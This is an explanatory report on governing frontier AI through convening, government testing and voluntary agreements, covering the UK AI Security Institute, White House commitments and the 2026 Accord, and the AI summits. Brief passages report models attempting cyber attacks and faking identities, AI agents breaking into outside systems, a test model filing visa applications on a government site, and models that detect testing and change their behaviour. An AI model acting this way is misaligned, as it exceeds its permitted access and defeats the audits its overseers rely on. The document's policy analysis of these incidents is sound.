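# Governing frontier AI without new legislation: convening, government testing and voluntary agreements

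## What a government can do before it passes a law

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering questions about chemistry and summarising contracts. The UK government's 2024 consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, gives much the same definition. The definition sets no fixed technical threshold, so the frontier moves each time a company releases a more capable model.

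Some governments have passed laws about frontier AI models, as the European Union did in 2024. Others have relied mostly on meetings, voluntary testing and promises from the companies. The United Kingdom is the clearest example, and its ministers have claimed the approach makes the country a world leader in AI safety.

Developers are the companies that train frontier models. There are few of them because training is expensive, and the best known include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, cites an estimate that the computing power used to train the most capable models has grown about fourfold a year. Britain has a partial claim to Google DeepMind, since DeepMind's founders set it up in London in 2010, but Google bought it in 2014. Ownership matters because a developer risks most by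 refusing its home government, that of the country where it is based. For all four companies, that is ultimately the US government.

Governments want to see models before release because even the makers do not always know what a new model can do until someone tests it. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said in October 2023 that the only people testing frontier models were the people building them, and that the country should not rely on companies "marking their own homework". The UK government also pointed out that a single flaw in a general-purpose model can do harm in both healthcare and recruitment if products in both fields are built on it. Testing before release also gives a company that finds a dangerous capability the chance to add safeguards, restrict who may use the model or hold it back. Once the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained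 model) for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies.

Not everyone accepted this reasoning. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) recorded sceptics' complaints that people who warned of catastrophe had not explained how it would happen, and that the warnings drew attention away from jobs and discrimination. The second complaint still stands, but the first is now weaker, at least for computer security. In August 2026 the British weekly Eastern Eye reported that government testers had, within a few weeks, identified models attempting cyber attacks and creating fake online identities.

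### Statutes, existing law and arrangements without legal force

A statute, which is a law passed by a legislature, can create duties, powers and penalties. The leading statute on frontier models is the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024. Its drafters singled out models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), a threshold that only a handful of models had exceeded when they proposed it.

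A government can apply existing laws to AI, even if they were passed for other purposes. In Britain, the data protection regulator has used its ordinary powers against organisations whose AI systems handle personal data. The competition regulator published a review in September 2023 that found the models underlying AI systems could let a few firms entrench their market power. Governments can also use procurement law, which governs how public bodies buy goods and services. In 2024, the UK government proposed to consult on making a minimum standard of good practice compulsory for companies that sell AI to the public sector.

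Most of this law applies to whoever uses an AI system, and much less of it to whoever made the underlying model. The same government paper gives an invented example of this gap. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool that rejects a well-qualified applicant, and she brings a discrimination claim. The bias comes from a foundation model (a large model that other firms adapt to their own products), which a foreign company trained on skewed employment data. The accountancy firm would probably still be liable under equality law. The government conceded that many British regulators can struggle to enforce existing rules against the designers of the most powerful models, and that such models do not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit.

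A government can also apply an existing law, such as export control, directly to a developer. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic, the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the issue narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, but it complied and switched off both models for every customer. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export control against a particular frontier model.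 Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported on 30 June that the Commerce Department had lifted the order after a review.

So a government without a frontier AI statute may still have the power to take a model off the market for eighteen days. American customers also lost access, although the order did not mention them. Compliance was not voluntary, so it would be a mistake to count this as a success for cooperation. Most governments could not do the same, because the United States relied on the company and its models being there.

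In the broad sense, a non-statutory lever is any means of influencing developers that needs no new statute, which would include the export order. A narrower and more contested group of levers rests on no legal power over developers at all, so a company can refuse without breaking the law. Procurement is a borderline case because a company may decline a particular contract, but a condition that binds every public buyer is a rule.

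### The levers one by one

**Convening**, the oldest of these tools, means bringing governments, companies and experts together and setting the agenda. It can produce a shared text, and it makes a company's refusal public. A House of Lords committee suggested in 2018 that Britain should host a global summit on the ethical use of AI. In November 2023 the government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Convening does not guarantee agreement. At about the same time, Britain's Intellectual Property Office convened AI developers and copyright holders to write a voluntary code on the use of copyright material, but by February 2024 the government had reported that the group would not agree on one.

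**Testing by agreement** gives a government first-hand knowledge. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Pre-deployment access lets an outside body run such tests before public release. The developer provides access, the government provides testers, and the developer gets the results in time to act on them. Britain founded the AI Safety Institute for this purpose in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Leading companies promised it priority access. Under its founding remit, AISI discusses safeguards with the developer and informs the rest of government if it finds a dangerous capability. The remit does not include certifying models as safe, because ministers doubted that the available techniques could justify it.

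**Publishing findings** can influence a developer through customers, investors, journalists and foreign governments, who can compare the company's account of its model with an independent one. In December 2025 AISI issued its first public overview of the field, which drew on two years of testing in areas such as cyber security, biology and autonomous behaviour, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). A government can also ask companies to publish information themselves. Before the Bletchley summit the British technology secretary asked seven frontier companies for their safety policies, and all seven published them. Publishing findings can conflict with testing, since a company may give access more freely if the results stay private. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI keeps much of its research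 private.

**Offering what companies lack** is closer to a trade. To find out whether its model gives real help towards a biological or nuclear weapon, a developer needs people who can tell which details are dangerous. Much of that knowledge is classified, so the developer also needs premises and networks where those people may lawfully discuss it. Governments have both. Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director in May 2026, had been a senior AI officer at GCHQ, the British intelligence and cyber agency. A state can also offer computing power and public contracts, but their appeal depends heavily on the company's size. In 2023 the UK committed over £1.5 billion to public supercomputers, which is a large sum for a university or a start-up but much less tempting to the leading developers. Peter Kyle, as technology secretary, said he was dealing with companies that outspent the entire British state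 on innovation. Classified knowledge is probably the better offer, because a company cannot simply buy it.

**The threat of a law** gives a developer a reason to behave well now, in the hope of avoiding a statute or getting a milder one, but only if the developer believes the threat. The UK government said in 2024 that every country would eventually need legislation on AI, and set out when it would act: if existing safeguards were no longer adequate, if it lacked confidence that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures, if existing legal powers could not deal with the risk, and if a targeted rule could do so without unduly reducing innovation and competition. Without a statute, however, a government sees only what companies choose to show it, which makes it hard to judge whether they are keeping their promises. The Labour Party, which won the election of July 2024, had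 promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but the government had not yet delivered them when Ritchie and colleagues wrote a year later, and the delay presumably weakened the threat.

Many of these levers end in a voluntary commitment, a public promise by a developer that no court or regulator can enforce as such. None of the five can compel a company to hand over a model, order it to stop training or selling one, or fine it for breaking a promise. AISI does not approve or ban models, and its researchers do not learn how companies train the leading ones, as The Star reports. Companies can decline its requests. A voluntary arrangement also does not cover firms that never joined it. The UK government acknowledged both problems in 2024, when it wrote that competition to release increasingly capable systems might pull commercial incentives away from the public good, and that voluntary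 governance would become much harder if more firms reached the frontier.

### What international leadership would consist of

British documents on AI use the word "leadership" so often that it needs a testable definition. The amount of government activity is a poor measure of it. Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, noted that the UK had more national AI policies than any country except the United States, but that such figures don't show whether the policies produced better outcomes. They looked instead for initiatives that are new, that have an effect and that other countries copy.

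The easiest kind of influence to check is whether other countries copy an institution. In 2015 Britain's financial regulator launched a "regulatory sandbox", in which firms try out new products under the regulator's supervision, often with real data. Regulators around the world adopted the idea, and the EU put it into the draft AI Act. AISI's influence can be checked in the same way, by looking at whether other states build similar bodies and give them staff and access to models. The United States set up its own institute around the same time as Britain, so institutes founded later elsewhere are better evidence of imitation.

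A change in company conduct is harder to establish, because it requires knowing what the companies would have done anyway. The seven safety policies published before the Bletchley summit followed a direct request from the British government, which is fairly good evidence that the government influenced what companies disclosed. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, developers promised to adopt frameworks for managing severe risks, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had them. The promise is better evidence of influence on companies that had no framework, if they then wrote one and followed it.

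The most demanding test of a summit is whether governments sign common rules and carry them out. Signing alone demands little of them. The Bletchley Declaration recorded a shared view of the risks and the need to cooperate, but it gave signatories few specific duties that anyone could later check. Before that summit, Chatham House proposed a less demanding standard: a shared understanding of the major risks, help for governments that lacked knowledge of AI, a voice for countries without significant AI capacity, and another host willing to continue the series. South Korea and France met the last condition by agreeing to host, which is evidence of momentum, though a series of meetings can go on for years without changing what any laboratory does.

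### The Brussels effect and the London effect

Most discussion of how one jurisdiction shapes technology elsewhere starts from the "Brussels effect", legal scholar Anu Bradford's term. The EU has a large market and capable regulators. A company that wants European customers must meet European standards, and it often applies them everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. It then has a reason to press other governments to adopt similar rules, since it already bears the cost of compliance. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls the effect *de facto* when products change outside Europe and *de jure* when other states adopt similar rules. The EU's data protection regulation of 2018 had both effects.

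In October 2023 Chatham House argued that any "London effect" on AI would rest, at least at first, on Britain's convening power and the example it set. Britain has no sanction comparable to the EU's power to shut a company out of a market of hundreds of millions of people, so a London effect would last only as long as others found the British example worth following or the British invitation worth accepting. Ritchie and colleagues similarly note that the UK lacks the United States' direct influence over the industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight.

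Analysts disagree about whether the Brussels effect extends to AI. The Centre for European Reform's *In tech, the death of the Brussels effect is greatly exaggerated* (2023) expected the EU to keep the most influence over technology rules whatever London and Washington did. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) judged the effect less apparent for AI than for online shopping and social media. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, found few imitators of the AI Act, with Canada and Brazil the closest. That is evidence only about the *de jure* effect. CEPA allows that a few large companies might still build a single version of their products to European specifications, and that their suppliers would then have to meet the same requirements.

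A weaker Brussels effect would not by itself strengthen a London effect. CEPA has also written of a "Brit Effect", in which Britain moves early and larger powers feel obliged to respond. It argues that British influence can be decisive when the agenda favours innovation, but that Britain lacks the market power to make technology companies comply with restrictions. That distinction fits frontier AI fairly well. Roberts and colleagues saw a different danger, that international companies would follow European rules in Britain too and leave the lighter British regime with little to govern.

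### Britain's starting point in 2023

The UK government set out its initial policy in a white paper in March 2023. It announced no new AI legislation and no new regulator. Instead, it asked existing regulators to interpret five principles within their own fields: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and the ability to contest a decision and obtain redress. The principles had no statutory force and the regulators received no new powers, because the government thought early rules might stifle innovation and quickly become outdated. Roberts and colleagues thought the approach sensible for many uses of AI, since a regulator of medicines or policing knows the context better than a general authority would. But they thought it unlikely to be adequate for general-purpose models. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee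 on AI, called it "toothless exhortation". In February 2024 the government kept the principles non-statutory and promised regulators £10 million to build up their expertise. It also admitted that the developers of the most capable general-purpose systems had the least clear legal responsibilities of anyone in the industry.

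## White House agreements with AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Most frontier AI developers are American, so voluntary commitments should work at least as well with the White House as with any other government. The Biden administration obtained eight commitments in 2023, in a three-page document, and Donald Trump signed a one-page accord with six companies in September 2026. Between the two, the US government founded an institute that tests models by agreement with their developers, much as AISI does in Britain.

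### The eight commitments of 2023

Seven companies made the commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, after launching its own AI product. According to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the companies promised to:

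1. test models by "red-teaming", in which the company's staff and outsiders deliberately try to make a system do harm, and cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber capabilities, autonomous behaviour and risks to society;
2. share information with governments and other companies about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
3. protect unreleased model weights from theft, including theft by insiders;
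4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop ways for people to recognise AI-made sound and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short and how they performed in safety tests;
7. do research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer, and help students, workers and citizens to understand and benefit from it.

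The July signatories limited these promises to models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier, and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. A company that trailed its rivals could have released new models for years without the promises covering any of them. In September the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the company's own most advanced one, which closed most of that gap.

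The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, which was binding, but nobody undid the commitments, perhaps because they contained so little to repeal. The White House had not created a body to monitor the companies or required them to report on their progress.

### Scoring the sixteen companies

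In a study published in August 2025, Wang and colleagues, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford universities, tried to do the monitoring themselves. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each quoted from the White House text, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. For the commitment on model weights, for example, they asked three questions: whether the company describes its cybersecurity for weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it restricts access to the staff who need it.

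The researchers asked thirty questions about each of sixteen companies, which required 480 decisions. Two of the four researchers made each decision separately, using only material the companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363 decisions, about three-quarters, and the full team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments. For example, the companies had promised to work on "advancing privacy" without indicating how much work would be enough.

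The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the September group. Both groups had at least fifteen months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect the gap arose because the earlier signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. The six highest scorers were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier AI, and this supports the same explanation.

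Companies did worst on the security of model weights. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and Apple. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three conditions, and only Anthropic mentioned a programme against insider threats. Wang and colleagues give two different averages for this commitment, 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. Only the 17% figure fits their counts, because with eleven companies at zero and none of the other five meeting all three conditions, the average cannot be higher than about 21%.

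That low score does not prove that the companies left their weights unprotected. Companies have good reason not to describe their defences to potential thieves, and some of the signatories hardly train models. But each of the three conditions had at least one company that met it publicly, so the others could probably have disclosed more. The second-lowest score, 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, is harder to excuse, because a reward attracts reports only if people know about it. Eight companies scored zero on that measure too.

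A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a promise, so the company may have kept it without announcing it. Only the sixth commitment was a promise to publish anything. Some marks are too generous. The commitment on labelling sound and images had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models got full marks. Among the eight companies that do make them, the average was 84%. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

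We also can't tell from the scores whether the White House changed what the companies did. Every company published information about its models' capabilities, but a company trying to sell a model would do that anyway. Wang and colleagues recognised the problem and recommended that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify what they had done differently because of it.

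An earlier check using a different method reached similar conclusions. On the first anniversary of the commitments, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. The magazine found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing and public reporting. Companies are unlikely to understate their own work to a journalist, so the similar findings make it less likely that the gaps are just an effect of the scoring. The leading developers seem to have done much of what they promised, but it is unclear how much of it they would have done without being asked.

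### The testing institute and the order of June 2026

Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the mark for sharing information with the government. Both shared it through the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2024 the institute signed a memorandum of understanding with each company that gave institute staff direct access to models to assess the risks. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

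All sixteen companies belonged to the institute's consortium, a much larger forum. Wang and colleagues counted membership as joining a forum for sharing information, but they found no evidence that companies used it to give the government non-public information. At the end of 2024, an official could truthfully have said that every signatory was working with the institute, although only two had earned the mark by giving it access to their models.

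On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order directing officials to set up a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before public release, apparently because of the cybersecurity risks, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The export order against Anthropic followed ten days later. The two orders had different legal bases, but a developer deciding whether to volunteer its next model would have known about both.

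By September officials had drawn up a framework for the reviews but had not published it. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release it. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), objected to a confidential process for giving the government priority access to frontier models. The objection is fair, because outsiders can't judge whether the government or the companies are following a framework they can't read. Wang and colleagues could score the 2023 commitments, vague as they were, because they were public.

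### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The next White House agreement was public from the start. On 29 September 2026, Trump had lunch with nearly two dozen technology executives and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six of them: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI, and that same day Trump ordered federal agencies to use it.

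*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that he sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at the dinner, and that he circulated a draft before the lunch while Huang gathered support for it. Two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. The White House provided the venue and the president's signature, but the terms came largely from the industry they were meant to restrain.

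The signatories wrote that every company training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
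2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems are dealt with.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The clause about hacking addressed a current concern, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into other organisations' systems.

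The accord is worded partly as advice to the whole industry and partly as a promise by the six companies that signed it. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, pointed out that the four layers are things companies "should" put in place. But the passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) include a closing statement that each signatory is committed to these controls and audits whether or not a law requires them.

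Neither agreement is enforceable. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the Accord has no penalties, no federal agency in charge of compliance and no certification process. The Accord also leaves open who the auditors will be and what they must test. MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) reports harsher criticism from two Australian law professors. Kimberlee Weatherall of the University of Sydney said that the companies could define for themselves what counts as safety. Jeannie Paterson of the University of Melbourne warned that self-regulation might produce only minimal safeguards.

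There is still a reasonable case for the Accord. National Law Review compares it with the rules for banks and public companies, where managers are not the only judges of whether their controls work. It adds that detailed technical rules for AI could quickly become obsolete, and that developers know things about their models that regulators don't. The Accord was also a real change of position for the administration. Trump had called fears of AI catastrophe a hoax, and Eastland reports that his officials had distrusted the groups best placed to evaluate models. Many of those groups have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters generally favour slower AI development.

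The Accord's effect inside the companies is less clear. Several signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already promised to use independent evaluators, and many developers already had internal safety teams. As with the 2024 Seoul promises, the effect is better judged by what happens at companies that had made no such promise before.

The political pressure was considerable. Midterm elections were five weeks away, and more than seven in ten voters in a Quinnipiac University poll preferred candidates who favoured stricter limits on AI. Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring says contains many of the same ideas as the Accord. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law over time. This could be preparation for a statute or a way to delay one, and Eastland describes the Accord as an attempt to sidestep new government rules.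 The threat of a law was probably part of the reason the companies signed, though nobody has shown that they would otherwise have refused.

The plan for regular meetings carries an antitrust risk, because competitors can break the law by agreeing on how to run their businesses. Crowell & Moring reports that private plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

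### The two texts compared

All six signatories except xAI had also made the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon had signed in July 2023 and were among the six highest scorers in the 2025 study, but they did not sign in 2026, although Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch. The terms differ more than the list of companies does.

| Subject | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord |
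|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those more powerful than the industry's best (July wording) or the company's own best (September wording) | Frontier models in general |
| Dangers | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber capabilities, autonomous behaviour, risks to society | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats, models entering systems in unintended ways |
| Who checks | Company staff and outside testers check the model | An internal team and an outside auditor check the company's controls |
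| Theft of weights | Cybersecurity, detection of insider threats, restricted access | Not among the four layers |
| Who learns the results | The public, through regular reports; governments and other companies, through information sharing | A committee of the company's own board |
| AI-made sound and images | Methods to help people recognise them | Not among the four layers |
| Duration | Until regulations cover the same issues | No timetable; laws may make sense later |
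| Penalties | None | None |

The 2023 text is more specific about what a company should do. Wang and colleagues drew 30 yes-or-no questions from it, and it would be difficult to draw half as many from the Accord. The Accord's first layer calls for "robust" internal controls, which would be as hard for them to assess as the promise to advance privacy. But an outsider could answer a few questions about the Accord with little room for argument, such as whether a company has an outside auditor and whether its board has an independent committee for this purpose. The Accord's institutions are therefore easier to check than its safety standards, provided the companies say what they have set up.

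*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a three-part test of accountability from the scholar Mark Bovens that helps to explain the trade-off. Outsiders must be able to observe what an organisation does, a competent body must be able to make the organisation justify itself, and that body must be able to impose consequences. The 2023 commitments partly met the first condition, because companies promised to publish reports. The Accord provides an internal version of the second, since the auditor and the safety teams report to a board committee that is supposed to see problems fixed. But the committee belongs to the company, and the signatories did not promise to publish the auditor's findings. Neither text meets the third condition.

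The auditor also faces a technical problem that hardly arose in 2023. Rost points out that recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, and that even full access to the weights and training records does not solve this. An auditor may therefore find it easier to confirm that a company has followed its own procedures than that its model is safe. Without agreed test standards, a company could satisfy the Accord with an audit that checks only its procedures.

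Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be worded precisely, suit each company's role in the industry, and give the public some way to verify compliance. The Accord's terms suit its signatories somewhat better than the 2023 text's did, because the signatories are a smaller and more similar group, although Nvidia is mainly a chip company. Its wording is less precise, however, and it does not improve public verification, since nothing in its four layers would produce the six-month progress report that the researchers wanted.

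### The task force and its demand for incident reports

Unlike the 2023 commitments, the Accord's four layers did not include telling the government about dangerous behaviour, but federal officials were demanding this within ten days. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (the consumer protection and competition agency); Emil Michael, the defence under secretary responsible for research; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

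An incident at Anthropic prompted its first action. On 8 October the company told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website, one in May and the rest in August. The department had processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems. The delay was awkward for a government trying to rely on voluntary disclosure. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes a pattern of AI companies disclosing such incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

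The next day the task force said that AI companies must report and fix security incidents involving their models. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, cites an Axios report that the task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. The statement mentioned no penalty or means of enforcement. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over developers. The demand came in the same weeks as a US request that companies withhold models from British testers.

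It is doubtful that the demand has any legal force. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Two days later Clayton said that Americans wanted to see the government as "the cop on the beat", but *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports that the task force was still considering mandatory reporting. If so, the obligation announced on 9 October was closer to a request than a legal requirement. Some American states, by contrast, have passed laws that require reports of critical incidents.

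The demand carries weight even without a reporting statute. Ferguson's agency can investigate companies under existing law, and Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, so a developer that hid an incident from this group would be taking a serious risk. The officials themselves warned companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification or inadequate corrective action. The pressure to comply comes from what the government might do with its other powers, which is much less predictable than a rule with a deadline and a fine.

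The task force has also taken over the follow-up to the Accord. At the October meeting it adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, will run a working group on the Accord, and Michael will build the system through which developers report incidents. The president's science advisers will write a study of the risks, with a part on "model control and accountability". Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that the task force also set up committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement. These steps give officials a way to follow up on the companies' promises, something no official had in 2023. They are still preparations, and none of them involves checking whether a signatory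 has hired an auditor or appointed a board committee.

The task force met again on 12 November. Michael described progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents, and members discussed how to get banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to disclose AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. As CNA explains, much of the current sharing of cyber threat information depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. When companies monitor their networks for attacks, the act protects them from wiretapping and surveillance rules they might otherwise break. The act was due to expire in December, so Congress would have to pass a law to keep these legal protections for even voluntary sharing.

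## The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government hosted the first of four AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Most of the people it invited represented foreign governments and companies, so it lacked the influence over them that let Donald Trump, as president, gather the heads of American AI companies for lunch. South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit together in May 2024, France hosted the third in February 2025, and India hosted the fourth in February 2026.

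### Bletchley: a narrow subject and a wide guest list

When Britain announced its summit in June 2023, critics complained that governments already had enough places to discuss AI, including the Global Partnership on AI. Chatham House replied that this one would have a distinct subject, the danger that the most powerful models might help people do serious harm or behave unexpectedly. The narrow focus was also practical. Only a few companies and countries could build such models, so a small meeting could include the most important participants, and they did not have to settle every other argument about AI first.

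The guests at Bletchley included the EU and the large Western economies, but also Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Chile and Indonesia, none of which was home to a frontier AI developer. China was the most important guest, because it and the United States lead the development of AI, and neither has much reason to restrain its companies if the other does not even accept that there is a danger. Chatham House thought Britain could act as a broker between the two countries, the EU and the companies.

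China joined the statement of principle but not the statement on testing models before release, which a smaller group agreed on the second day. According to *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), that group consisted of the EU, ten countries and ten companies, none of them Chinese. Britain therefore limited anything that involved access to models to the smaller group.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) is a statement of principle. Its signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through misuse or because a model does not do what people intend. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also agreed that frontier developers have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including by testing their systems. It was useful to have both the United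 States and China on record as accepting these points.

The signatories promised much less than they acknowledged. They resolved to keep cooperating, build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and support an international research network. They planned to develop risk-based policies, but added that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and laws. They encouraged developers to be open, in ways that suited the context, about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. No government had to pass a law, test a model or report on its progress. Their promise to meet again in 2024 was the easiest for an outsider to check, and they kept it.

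### Seoul: the companies' promises

The Seoul Declaration of 21 May 2024 had fewer signatories. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the EU and the same ten countries that had backed the testing statement at Bletchley. Ritchie and colleagues note that China did not sign but did not rule out taking part in future.

The next day, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The thresholds would define when a model's capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon, pose a severe risk if nothing is done to reduce it. There is little sign that the nations finished this work. In March 2026, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) still recommended that governments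 agree on such "red lines" before a crisis.

The companies made more precise promises than the governments did. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, and four more had joined by February 2025. The original sixteen included the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI, although China's government had not joined the Declaration.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the central terms. A company assesses the risks of a model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explains what it will do if a model reaches one, and publishes all this in a safety framework. It promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot bring the risk below the threshold.

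Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI says it will not release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI then requires safeguards even during development. The company decides where the thresholds lie, whether a model has reached them and whether the safeguards are good enough, and the Seoul text did not give any of those decisions to a government.

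### How many companies kept them

The companies had promised to publish their frameworks before the Paris summit. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. The best count comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and that proposed such frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a framework in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. All twelve are among the twenty signatories.

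Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and nine of the other seventeen signatories wrote one afterwards. The timing suggests that the summit had some influence on those nine, since Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the deadline. METR had already counted the same twelve companies in March 2025, so no other signatory published a framework in the following nine months.

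The eight others include all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) and Mistral, the leading French developer. France hosted the summit that served as the deadline. Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had not published a framework either. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* treats IBM and Samsung as partial cases. IBM summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's document covers AI that runs on its devices.

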